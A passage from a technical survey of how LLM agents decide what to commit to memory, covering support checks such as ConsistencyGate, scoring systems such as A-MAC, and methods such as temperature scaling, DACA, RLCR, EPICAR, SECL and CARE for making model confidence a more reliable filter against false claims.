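A support check can also pass false claims that appear in the conversation. In some of the *HaluMem* conversations, the assistant mentions a false memory and the user doesn't confirm it. The five systems ignored between 45% and 81% of these distractors. Kang and colleagues' models ignored only 18% to 34%, even though the entries they wrote were far more accurate overall. (Their results table marks lower as better, but Chen and colleagues define the measure as the share ignored, so higher is better.) This is partly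 because these models store much more of everything, whereas the system that ignored 81% of distractors also missed 85% of the facts it should have stored. A support check should therefore consider who made a claim as well as whether it appears in the transcript.

### Five ratings and a threshold

*ConsistencyGate* measures support. It shows the model a source text and a candidate claim, and asks for a number from 0 (unsupported or contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). The prompt tells the model not to use outside knowledge. The gate asks five times and averages the ratings $s_k$:

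$$\hat p = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s_k.$$

The gate commits a claim to memory if the claim's average rating, $\hat p$, is at least 0.7. Ratings of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 average 0.68, so the gate would reject that claim.

Repeating the question helped only slightly. In a test on synthetic data with Qwen2.5-32B and a threshold that rose as the memory filled, 6.9% of admitted claims were wrong with one rating, 5.9% with five and 5.6% with ten. The threshold mattered more. With five ratings, raising a fixed threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the share of wrong claims from 6.9% to 1.2%, and raising it further to 0.9 changed nothing.

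A faster version adds the source text to the P(True) check described earlier and runs it once. It takes 23 to 28 milliseconds per claim, compared with about 260 to 360 for five ratings. It did at least as well as five ratings on short, structured texts, but for all four models tested, it did worse on real conversations. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, 40.0% of the claims it accepted were wrong, compared with 34.1% for five ratings.

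### Tests with planted errors

The synthetic test used five short texts, such as a recipe and a spacecraft's mission log, with 1,000 correct claims and 1,000 wrong ones planted by the researchers. The gate cut the share of wrong claims from 50% to 1.2% and kept essentially all the correct ones. But some planted errors were very easy to spot, because the method for creating them could replace a name with the word "Another" or add "which is incorrect" to the claim. The paper treats this result as an upper bound.

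The other two tests used existing collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and MSC. The researchers took a correct fact, such as "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago", changed one detail (Sweden to Germany), and presented both versions to the agent as new messages. With Qwen2.5-32B, the false share fell only to 34.1% on LoCoMo, where the gate kept 58% of the correct facts, and to 36.7% on MSC, where it kept 93%.

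We can work out the error pass rates from these figures. LoCoMo had 50 correct facts and 50 planted errors. The gate kept 58% of the correct facts, which is 29. If it also admitted $w$ errors, then

$$\frac{w}{29 + w} = 0.341, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = 29 \times \frac{0.341}{0.659} \approx 15.$$

MSC had 41 correct facts and 41 errors. The gate kept 38 of the correct facts and, by the same calculation, 22 of the errors. The table shows the results for all four models.

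| Model | LoCoMo, correct kept | LoCoMo, errors admitted | MSC, correct kept | MSC, errors admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30 of 50 | 7 of 50 (14%) | 38 of 41 | 14 of 41 (34%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26 of 50 | 11 of 50 (22%) | 39 of 41 | 26 of 41 (63%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 of 50 | 8 of 50 (16%) | 38 of 41 | 18 of 41 (44%) |

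Qwen's gate admitted 30% of the errors on LoCoMo and 54% on MSC. It also kept far more of the correct facts on MSC, so the share of admitted facts that were false was similar on the two collections.

These samples are small, so Qwen's true error pass rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44% on LoCoMo and from 39% to 68% on MSC, if we treat the planted errors as independent. Some of the admitted errors may also have been true. In one case the planted error was a wrong date, but the writer left out the date and stored only that two people had attended a dance class together. In another, the gate admitted "Melanie is into pottery", which the test counted as wrong although the memory listed pottery among Melanie's hobbies.

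A bigger problem is that the researchers put the correct facts into memory before the test, and the gate checked each new claim against what it retrieved from memory. The test therefore measures whether a claim agrees with a memory that already holds the right answer. A deployed agent usually hears a fact for the first time, when its memory has nothing to support it. Even with this help, Qwen's gate rejected 42% of the correct facts on LoCoMo, often because the speakers stated them indirectly or in several places.

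### When only one claim in twenty is wrong

In practice, far fewer than half of a good writer's claims are wrong. The false-share formula from earlier lets us apply Qwen's pass rates to 1,000 candidates of which 50, or 5%, are wrong:

| | LoCoMo rates | MSC rates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims admitted | 551 of 950 | 880 of 950 |
| Wrong claims admitted | 15 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| False share after the gate | 2.7% | 3.0% |
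| Correct claims rejected for each wrong one stopped | 11 | 3 |

If the writer's own mistakes are about as easy to spot as the planted ones, the gate lowers the false share from 5% to about 3% in both cases. At the LoCoMo rates, it blocks 35 wrong claims and 399 correct ones. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, that is worthwhile only if storing a wrong claim does more than about 11 times as much harm as storing a correct one does good. The ratio was 19 in the earlier contract example, so the gate would still be worth using there, but not for a memory of users' favourite films, where an error does little harm.

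A system can lose fewer correct claims by repairing doubtful entries instead of discarding them whole. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) describes a check that compares each entry with the most relevant turn of the conversation, using a model that judges whether one text implies another. If the entry fails, the system splits it into smaller facts and keeps those that pass. A language model then corrects or discards the others.

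### Confidence as one score among five

*Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* presents a system called A-MAC, which scores a candidate $m$ by adding up five measures, each between 0 and 1:

$$S(m) = w_1 U + w_2 C + w_3 N + w_4 R + w_5 T.$$

- $U$ is utility, a language model's rating of how useful the claim will be later.
- $C$ is confidence, the overlap in wording between the claim and earlier turns of the conversation.
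- $N$ is novelty, how different the claim is from everything in memory.
- $R$ is recency, which halves about every 69 hours.
- $T$ is content type, which is higher for lasting information such as preferences than for passing moods.

The weights add up to 1. The researchers chose them, along with the threshold, to match labels showing which memories were worth keeping.

Content type had the largest learned weight. The full system had an F1 of 0.583. F1 combines the share of admitted memories that were worth keeping with the share of worthwhile memories that were admitted. Removing content type lowered F1 by 0.107, while removing confidence lowered it by 0.015.

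The labels recorded whether a memory was worth keeping and didn't specifically test whether it was true, so this result doesn't show that checking claims is unimportant. The confidence measure is also weak at catching errors. "Caroline moved from Germany 4 years ago" shares six of its seven words, in the same order, with the correct sentence, which has "Sweden" instead of "Germany", so its overlap score would be about 0.86. A correct paraphrase in different words could easily score lower.

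With equal weights, a claim with no support would lose only 0.2 points. If its other four scores were each 0.9, its total would be 0.72, well above the 0.55 threshold that worked best in the researchers' validation tests. A developer who wants to keep unsupported claims out should require support separately and use the other scores to decide which supported claims to store.

### Why a gate can reject new facts

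The facts most worth storing are new to the model, and it gives them a low probability before it reads the source. Suppose it gives a 2% chance that a supplier's notice period is 90 days, then reads a contract that says so. If a contract is 100 times as likely to say 90 days when that is the true figure as when it isn't, the odds rise from 2:98 to 200:98, a probability of 67%. A gate that requires 90% confidence would reject the claim. If the model had started at 95%, the same contract would have raised its confidence above 99.9%, and the gate would have stored a claim the model already rated as likely.

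A gate that ignores the source does even worse. The 90-day claim has a surprise of 5.6 bits (the measure from the first section, here $-\log_2 p$), so a gate that requires a prior probability of at least 0.90 rejects it, along with any other claim above 0.15 bits.

Checking whether a document supports a claim avoids this problem if the gate compares the claim only with the new document. If the gate compares it with existing memory, as *ConsistencyGate* did in its conversation tests, a real change looks like an error. For example, "Caroline moved from Germany" could be a planted error in one conversation and Caroline's own correction in another, and the same conflict with memory would count against both.

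*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) includes a gate that does the opposite. A language model compares each candidate with the most similar stored facts and labels it a duplicate, an addition, a contradiction or new. If the label is "contradiction", the system replaces the old fact with the new one. This keeps the memory current but lets a single false claim overwrite a correct entry. It would be safer to keep both versions with their dates and sources, and treat the new one as provisional until something confirms it. In the example above, a second independent contract of the same quality would raise the probability from 67% to 99.5%.

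Memory systems already miss many more updates than they get wrong. In Chen and colleagues' tests, five of the six systems missed more than half of the updates they should have made, and none got more than about 1% wrong. Chen and colleagues trace the misses mainly to memory writers that never stored the original fact, so gates weren't the cause. The low error rate is only weakly reassuring, because few claims reached the update stage. A gate that rejects contradictions would still add to the missed updates. Kang and colleagues' best model missed only 5% of updates. It can search older memories before writing, and it can hold back incomplete information until later turns complete it.

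### How prior belief affects what a model accepts

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how much a model's confidence in its own answer affects whether it accepts a different one from a document. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, 1,294 questions with and without a relevant document, and changed the answer in the document by varying amounts. For each 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, its chance of adopting the document's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

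Plausibility also affected whether GPT-4o accepted a document. Its own answer for the maximum daily dose of a drug was 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave the dose as 30 or 45 mg and rejected those that gave it as 3, 12 or 300 mg. Its prior belief therefore protected it from large errors, but not from the plausible error of 45 mg.

These older models generally accepted new information readily. When the document was right and the model was wrong, they adopted the document's answer in 79% to 90% of cases and kept their own in only 4% to 7%. The more common failure was accepting a false document when their own answer was correct, which GPT-4o did 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. The models were prompted to use the document, and a looser prompt made GPT-4 rely more on its own knowledge.

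Wu and colleagues also tried a correction similar to a confidence gate. The model answers once with the document and once without it. The correction ranks the model's confidence in each answer against its confidence in similar answers, then keeps the answer that ranks higher. For GPT-4o, this raised overall accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The rate of wrongly following the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the rate of wrongly keeping the model's own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Their test contained unusually many false documents. If most documents were accurate, the harm from rejecting more correct ones could outweigh the benefit.

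Newer models' own beliefs still interfere with tasks that they should answer from the supplied text alone. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on such tasks when the text contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way than when there was no conflict. Telling a model to ignore outside knowledge during a support check may therefore not fully work. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines a similar conflict in models that grade answers, between the reference answer they are given and their own beliefs.

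In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), GPT and Claude models were the most likely to keep their original answers when a document contradicted them, while Gemini was closer to open models. Models most commonly followed the document without noting the conflict. They were much more likely to keep their original answer when they pointed out the conflict in their explanation. Documents misled models most in psychology, where models also flagged conflicts least. If a model that checks memory writes behaves this way, it will tend to miss false claims that sound plausible and question true ones that are surprising.

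### Memories that store what is surprising

Some researchers have built memories that favour unexpected information. In Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, the memory is a small neural network whose weights change while the model reads. Its surprise at an input is the gradient of its loss, meaning the direction and size of the change that would make it recall that input better. The memory $M$ changes at each step $t$ as follows:

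$$M_t = M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\theta_t$ sets the weight of the current surprise. The term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ carries over some of the earlier surprise, so the memory also records what follows a surprising input. The full design gradually erases old content to make room for new content.

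*ATLAS* (2025) builds on this by measuring surprise over a window of text, since something worth remembering may not stay surprising for long. It also notes that this kind of learning typically doesn't carry over to a new context once the memory is cleared, so the method is closer to taking notes on one long text than to storing a claim permanently. *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the original *Titans* results hard to reproduce because the researchers had released no code and left several design choices unclear.

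*Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (Khadangi, 2026) describes a system that uses surprise to decide what to store in a longer-lasting memory. After each training pass, the system picks the most surprising positions in each sequence, up to eight by default, and stores the model's internal states at those whose surprise exceeds a threshold. It adjusts the threshold to keep the number of writes near a target. Removing the memory module raised a measure of forgetting from 0.44 to 0.76. But that module also retrieves stored states and replays old text during training, so this result doesn't show how much the surprise rule contributed.

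Neither system checks whether the surprising information is true. A misprint can be as surprising as a change in the law, and Khadangi warns that a model that retains more may also retain more incorrect information. Surprise is therefore more useful for ranking claims that have already passed a support check. In the supplier example, a system that checked support first would reject the misread 30 days, then rank the new 90-day figure above the familiar 60.

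## Ways to make the confidence signal more reliable

Developers can rescale a model's confidence, train the model to report it more accurately, or pay for true labels on some of the answers. Rescaling takes the least work, but it mostly corrects confidence that is too high or too low overall. A confidence filter can catch more errors without rejecting more correct answers only if the method also improves how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

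### Rescaling with or without labels

In temperature scaling, the developer picks the temperature that makes the known answers to a set of questions most probable:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_{n} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, T)$$

Here $y_n$ is the correct answer to question $x_n$. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to its chosen answer on every yes/no question but is right only 85% of the time. The best temperature is about 2.65, which lowers the 99% to 85%.

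*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* gets a similar correction without labels, by using a pre-trained model's confidence as the target. The method, called disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), works as follows:

1. The developer collects unlabelled questions of the kind the chat model will receive.
2. The chat model and a pre-trained model each give a probability to every answer option.
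3. The developer sets aside the questions on which the two models prefer different answers.
4. On the remaining questions, the developer picks the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the pre-trained model's.

If the pre-trained model averages 85% where the chat model says 99%, the temperature again comes out at roughly 2.65.

Without the third step, the temperature would end up too high. Suppose a question has two options, A and B. The chat model gives B 95%, while the pre-trained model gives A 70% and B 30%. No temperature can bring 95% below 50%, so the fit keeps improving however high the temperature goes. The 30% is also a poor target, because post-training usually makes a model more accurate and B may well be right.

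The researchers tested DACA on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a separate temperature for each subject. The table shows average ECE:

| Chat model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling with labels | DACA, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.129 | 0.084 | 0.078 |

DACA did about as well as temperature scaling with labels, though temperature scaling had only a small set of labelled questions per subject to learn from. DACA inherits the pre-trained model's mistakes. If both models give the same wrong answer with high confidence, DACA treats that confidence as correct.

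The researchers also report that DACA raised the accuracy of admitted answers at every threshold they tried. But lowering an overconfident model's scores also means that fewer answers pass a fixed threshold, so this result doesn't show that the scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Applying a single temperature to P(True) or to the model's stated confidence leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Using a separate temperature for each subject can change how answers from different subjects rank against each other, but not the order within a subject.

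Sometimes a model's confidence ranks its answers badly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could tell which answer came from a seventeen-year-old. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong. Claude Fable 5 tended to state higher confidence when it was right, but the correlation was only 0.12. The task is narrow and unusual, but a developer who found the same pattern elsewhere couldn't fix it by choosing a temperature.

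### A reward for honest probabilities

Ordinary reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards gives a model no reason to report its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence $q$. Its reward is

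$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. This means that a model gets the best average score by reporting the true probability.

To see why, suppose that an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is

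$$2p(1-q) - 2(1-p)q = 2(p-q).$$

The average reward rises with the stated confidence $q$ until $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right, and then falls. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40 and stating 50% earns 0.45.

The reward also has to favor correct answers. With $q = p$, the average reward simplifies to $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The Brier score alone wouldn't ensure this, because a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

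Some proper scoring rules fail even when developers add the reward for correctness. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, and with it the average reward for an honest model is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, plus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, right or wrong. If it states its confidence accurately, its expected reward is $-0.19$ for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, but 0 for one that is certain to be wrong. The model would therefore do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer than by making an honest guess. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scoring rules avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

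They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets:

| Model and confidence measure | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, AUROC | Other datasets, ECE |
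|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same model, probability of its answer's words | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| The same model, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR improved both temperature and discrimination. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was only slightly lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning (62.1% against 63.0%). Most of the gain came from the reward. Prompting alone, which asked the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, reduced ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

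On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's word probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, despite an ECE of 0.36. A developer whose questions all resembled HotpotQA might therefore do as well by keeping the ordinary model, reading its word probabilities and setting a new threshold. On the other datasets, RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers better.

On maths, a separate classifier ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR matched the classifier when Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty. But this extra training cut accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

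The RLCR model's confidence was also less coherent on unfamiliar datasets. When the model gave several conflicting answers to a question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. A gate that evaluated each answer separately could then accept two contradictory claims.

Zhang and colleagues argue that calibration rewards make models too cautious and less accurate, though the loss of accuracy in Damani and colleagues' own tests was small. They propose a different fix for the distillation method they studied, in which the student copies the confidence of a teacher that has seen the solution. With the fix, the student attempts each question several times and learns to state its success rate as its confidence. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, average confidence was 32 points above accuracy after ordinary distillation and 0.7 points below it with the fix. On science questions, average confidence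 went from 48 points above accuracy to 12 points below.

Training a model to state its success rate on a question as its confidence should help it tell easy questions from hard ones. But every answer to the same question then has the same target. If the model succeeds on 60% of attempts, it learns to state 60% confidence after its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

### Learning from wrong answers as well as right ones

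Developers often train reasoning models on their own correct solutions and throw away the rest. The model then gets no examples of what its mistakes look like. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, kept the wrong solutions and used them to teach self-assessment:

1. The model writes several solutions to each maths problem, and software compares the final answers with the known ones.
2. Correct solutions become examples of how to solve the problem.
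3. Every solution, right or wrong, also becomes an example of a question about itself: "Is the answer correct?" The target is "yes" or "no".
4. The researchers mix the two kinds of example, train the model on them, and repeat the process for three rounds.

The confidence score is the yes-or-no version of P(True) described earlier. The table compares this training with the usual method of keeping only correct solutions. The training used MATH problems and none from GSM8K.

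| Model | Training | MATH AUROC | MATH ECE | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Correct solutions only | 0.570 | 0.494 | 0.561 | 0.338 |
| Llama-3-8B | EPICAR | 0.595 | 0.415 | 0.565 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correct solutions only | 0.765 | 0.273 | 0.693 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-4B | EPICAR | 0.835 | 0.137 | 0.756 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct solutions only | 0.710 | 0.179 | 0.678 | 0.215 |
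| Qwen3-8B | EPICAR | 0.797 | 0.131 | 0.722 | 0.364 |

EPICAR mainly improves discrimination. On GSM8K, all six models tested had a higher AUROC with EPICAR than with training on correct solutions only, but four had a worse ECE. For a gate, better discrimination is more useful than better calibration, since a developer can correct a shifted temperature with a small labelled set. The gains vary a lot. For Llama-3-8B they were slight, and its AUROC on GSM8K was no better than before any training. GSM8K is also a maths dataset, so these results are weak evidence of how well the confidence ranking would hold up on supplier contracts.

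Xie and colleagues used a similar approach to improve both discrimination and calibration. They took Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned it on seven tasks along with questions about whether its own answers were correct. Average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, and ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. For maths and trivia, they trained the model on correct answers it had written itself, which protected its abilities. Training on the original GSM8K solutions cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%. The tests covered the same seven tasks as the training, so the results don't show whether the gains extend to other tasks.

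### Adjusting stated confidence during use

RLCR and EPICAR both need many questions with known answers. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, trained stated confidence without them, while the model was answering questions. Their system, SECL, uses P(True) as the target:

1. The system tracks the entropy of the model's output. A sustained rise suggests that the questions have changed, and starts a burst of training on the next 50 questions.
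2. For each question in the burst, a frozen copy of the original model computes P(True) for the answer and for several alternatives. Comparing them corrects for the model's habit of agreeing with whatever answer it sees.
3. If the result is close to the stated confidence, the system does nothing. Otherwise it trains the model to move its stated confidence a small step towards the result.

For example, if the model's stated confidence is 0.90 and the check gives 0.30, the new target is 0.825. The limit on each step keeps one bad check from changing the target much.

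Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on a stream of 2,000 questions from four datasets:

| Model | Stated confidence, ECE / AUROC | P(True) compared with alternatives, ECE / AUROC | Stated confidence after SECL, ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 / 0.510 | 0.065 / 0.694 | 0.050 / 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 / 0.684 | 0.120 / 0.718 | 0.083 / 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 / 0.558 | 0.141 / 0.650 | 0.056 / 0.548 |
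| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 / 0.600 | 0.154 / 0.675 | 0.110 / 0.521 |

SECL cut ECE by 56% to 78%, but AUROC fell for three of the four models. SECL learns from P(True) scores, and for all four models those scores ranked answers better than the confidence SECL produced. A gate should therefore use the P(True) scores directly. They take about six times as much compute as a single pass through the model, compared with 1.8 to 4.6 times for SECL, but they have to be computed only for candidates the gate might commit.

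The ECE results also depend on the order of the questions. When the researchers reversed the order of the four datasets, the reductions in ECE ranged from 16% to 60%. SECL trains without labels, but the researchers needed labels to compare settings, and they chose the settings partly from tests on the same stream.

An experiment with SECL shows how much the training target matters. When agreement among ten sampled answers replaced P(True) as the target, with the rest of SECL unchanged, Llama 3.2-3B's ECE rose to 0.432, far worse than the 0.170 it had before any training. The model had learned to match its confidence to the consistency of its answers.

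### What trained confidence follows on new subjects

Training on true labels should avoid this problem, since the target is correctness itself. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested what models learn from such training by training 10 open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The test questions came from topics absent from the training data. A probe on each model's activations produced the prediction before the model answered, and the researchers adjusted the model's weights along with the probe.

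The training worked well by the usual standard. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 for the original models' stated confidence and 0.73 for the trained predictions. Yax and colleagues then compared these predictions with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how far the model concentrated its probability on any one option:

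$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the $M$ options. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. Accuracy is 0.97 if the favourite is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

Qwen3.5-9B's confidence followed accuracy more closely when the test questions were similar to the training data, and consistency more closely when they were less similar. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were more distinct, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

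The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when the researchers tested them on science or medicine. The further a question was from the training data, the less confidence tracked accuracy and the more it tracked consistency. During training, confidence came to track consistency early, and accuracy later and only for familiar kinds of question. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns how well it performs on the topics it has practised, but can rely only on its own certainty for other topics.

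On new subjects, then, training makes the gate's confidence score more like an agreement score, so it misses the same errors. If a model firmly but wrongly believes that a supplier still requires 60 days' notice, its confidence will be high. The developer may have tested the gate carefully on older subjects and found few errors of this kind, because training had taught the model where it goes wrong on those subjects.

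Trained confidence is still useful on new subjects. A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is strong, and consistency is a good guide wherever the model knows the subject fairly well. The study tested only small, compressed models that answered without reasoning, and longer reasoning might expose some false beliefs. But more training on familiar subjects seems unlikely to solve the problem, so a developer needs labels from the new subjects.

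### Spending a few true labels

If labels are expensive, the developer must choose which answers to check. The experiment with masked labels described earlier showed that wrong majority answers cause much of the damage in self-training. In the same study, Wang, Lu and colleagues built a system called CARE that spends true labels on a fifth of the problems. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions, and CARE does one of three things:

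- **Trust.** A small classifier estimates the chance that the majority answer is right. CARE trains on the highest-scoring quarter of the problems without checking them, and gives less weight to those with lower estimates. (For the smallest model, it trusts only a tenth.)
- **Query.** For the remaining problems, a second classifier estimates how much harm a wrong majority answer would do in training. CARE gets the true answer for those with the highest estimates, up to 20% of all problems.
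- **Drop.** CARE leaves the other problems out of training.

The classifiers use the model's activations, the length of its solutions and the distribution of its answers. CARE also uses each true answer it obtains to train the classifiers, so they can adapt as the model changes.

The harm estimate is based on how much the wrong label distorts the rewards. The training method subtracts the average reward for a problem from each solution's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If $A$ is the list of resulting values with the true answer and $\tilde{A}$ the list with the majority answer, the harm is the distance between them, $\lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert$. For eight solutions, the formula gives:

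| The eight solutions | Harm |
|---|---|
| 5 share a wrong answer, 3 are right | 5.7 |
| 5 share a wrong answer, 3 have other wrong answers | 2.8 |
| All 8 share a wrong answer | 0 |

A label is most useful when the model sometimes finds the right answer but is being trained away from it. When all eight solutions give the same wrong answer, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them and CARE neither strengthens nor corrects the error. A system that saved the answer to memory or fine-tuned directly on it would not have this protection.

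The researchers compared CARE with other ways to use the same number of labels. Every method in the table except CARE and full labelling trained the model on the majority answer where the true answer wasn't available. The figures are average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

| Where the true labels went | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (TTRL) | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
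| Random problems | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Problems with the most varied answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| Problems with the lowest word probabilities | 22.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% |
| Most harmful errors, found using the true answers | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE beat TTRL by 2.5 to 7.1 percentage points and achieved 85% to 95% of the improvement from full labelling. Labelling the least certain problems barely helped and sometimes hurt. The most harmful errors are often ones that many of the solutions share.

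Much of CARE's advantage seems to come from dropping problems. It beat even the method that used the true answers to find the most harmful errors, because that method still trained on every other majority answer. The simpler methods also did better when the researchers dropped all their unlabelled problems, so a developer with a small budget could get part of the benefit by training only on labelled answers. However, CARE performed worse without the trusted answers.

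CARE has a weakness that matters for a gate, because it collects labels only for problems its first classifier flagged as doubtful and never checks the answers the classifier rated reliable. If the classifier wrongly rates a whole group of answers as reliable, CARE's labels won't directly reveal the error. A developer could reduce this risk by using part of the labeling budget to check a random sample of the answers rated reliable.

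### Confident errors at the same coverage

Most of the studies didn't directly measure whether these repairs would let a gate admit the same share of candidates with fewer confident errors, so the best available evidence is usually AUROC.

| Repair | What it needs | Temperature | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Some labelled answers | Better | Mostly unchanged |
| DACA | Unlabelled questions and a pre-trained model | Better | Mostly unchanged |
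| SECL | Unlabelled questions and training during use | Better | Worse on three of four models |
| RLCR | Thousands of labelled questions | Better, less so on new datasets | Better |
| EPICAR | Labelled problems | Mixed | Usually better |
| Xie and colleagues' fine-tuning | Labelled questions for each task | Better | Better on the tasks trained |
| CARE | True labels for a fifth of problems | Not its purpose | Depends on its own classifier |

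Temperature scaling and DACA are unlikely to reduce confident errors at the same coverage, and SECL may increase them. RLCR, EPICAR and Xie and colleagues' fine-tuning probably reduce them on familiar subjects, because all three train the model using its own right and wrong answers. CARE reduces the harm from wrong labels during training, but its results measure the trained model's accuracy, not the number of errors in CARE's trusted group.

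Even for the three most promising methods, a higher AUROC could come from better ranking among doubtful answers that a strict gate would reject anyway. To check this, a developer can rank a few hundred labelled answers from the relevant subject by confidence, before and after the repair, and count the wrong answers in the top half each time. If the count hasn't fallen, the repair hasn't improved the gate, even if AUROC rose.
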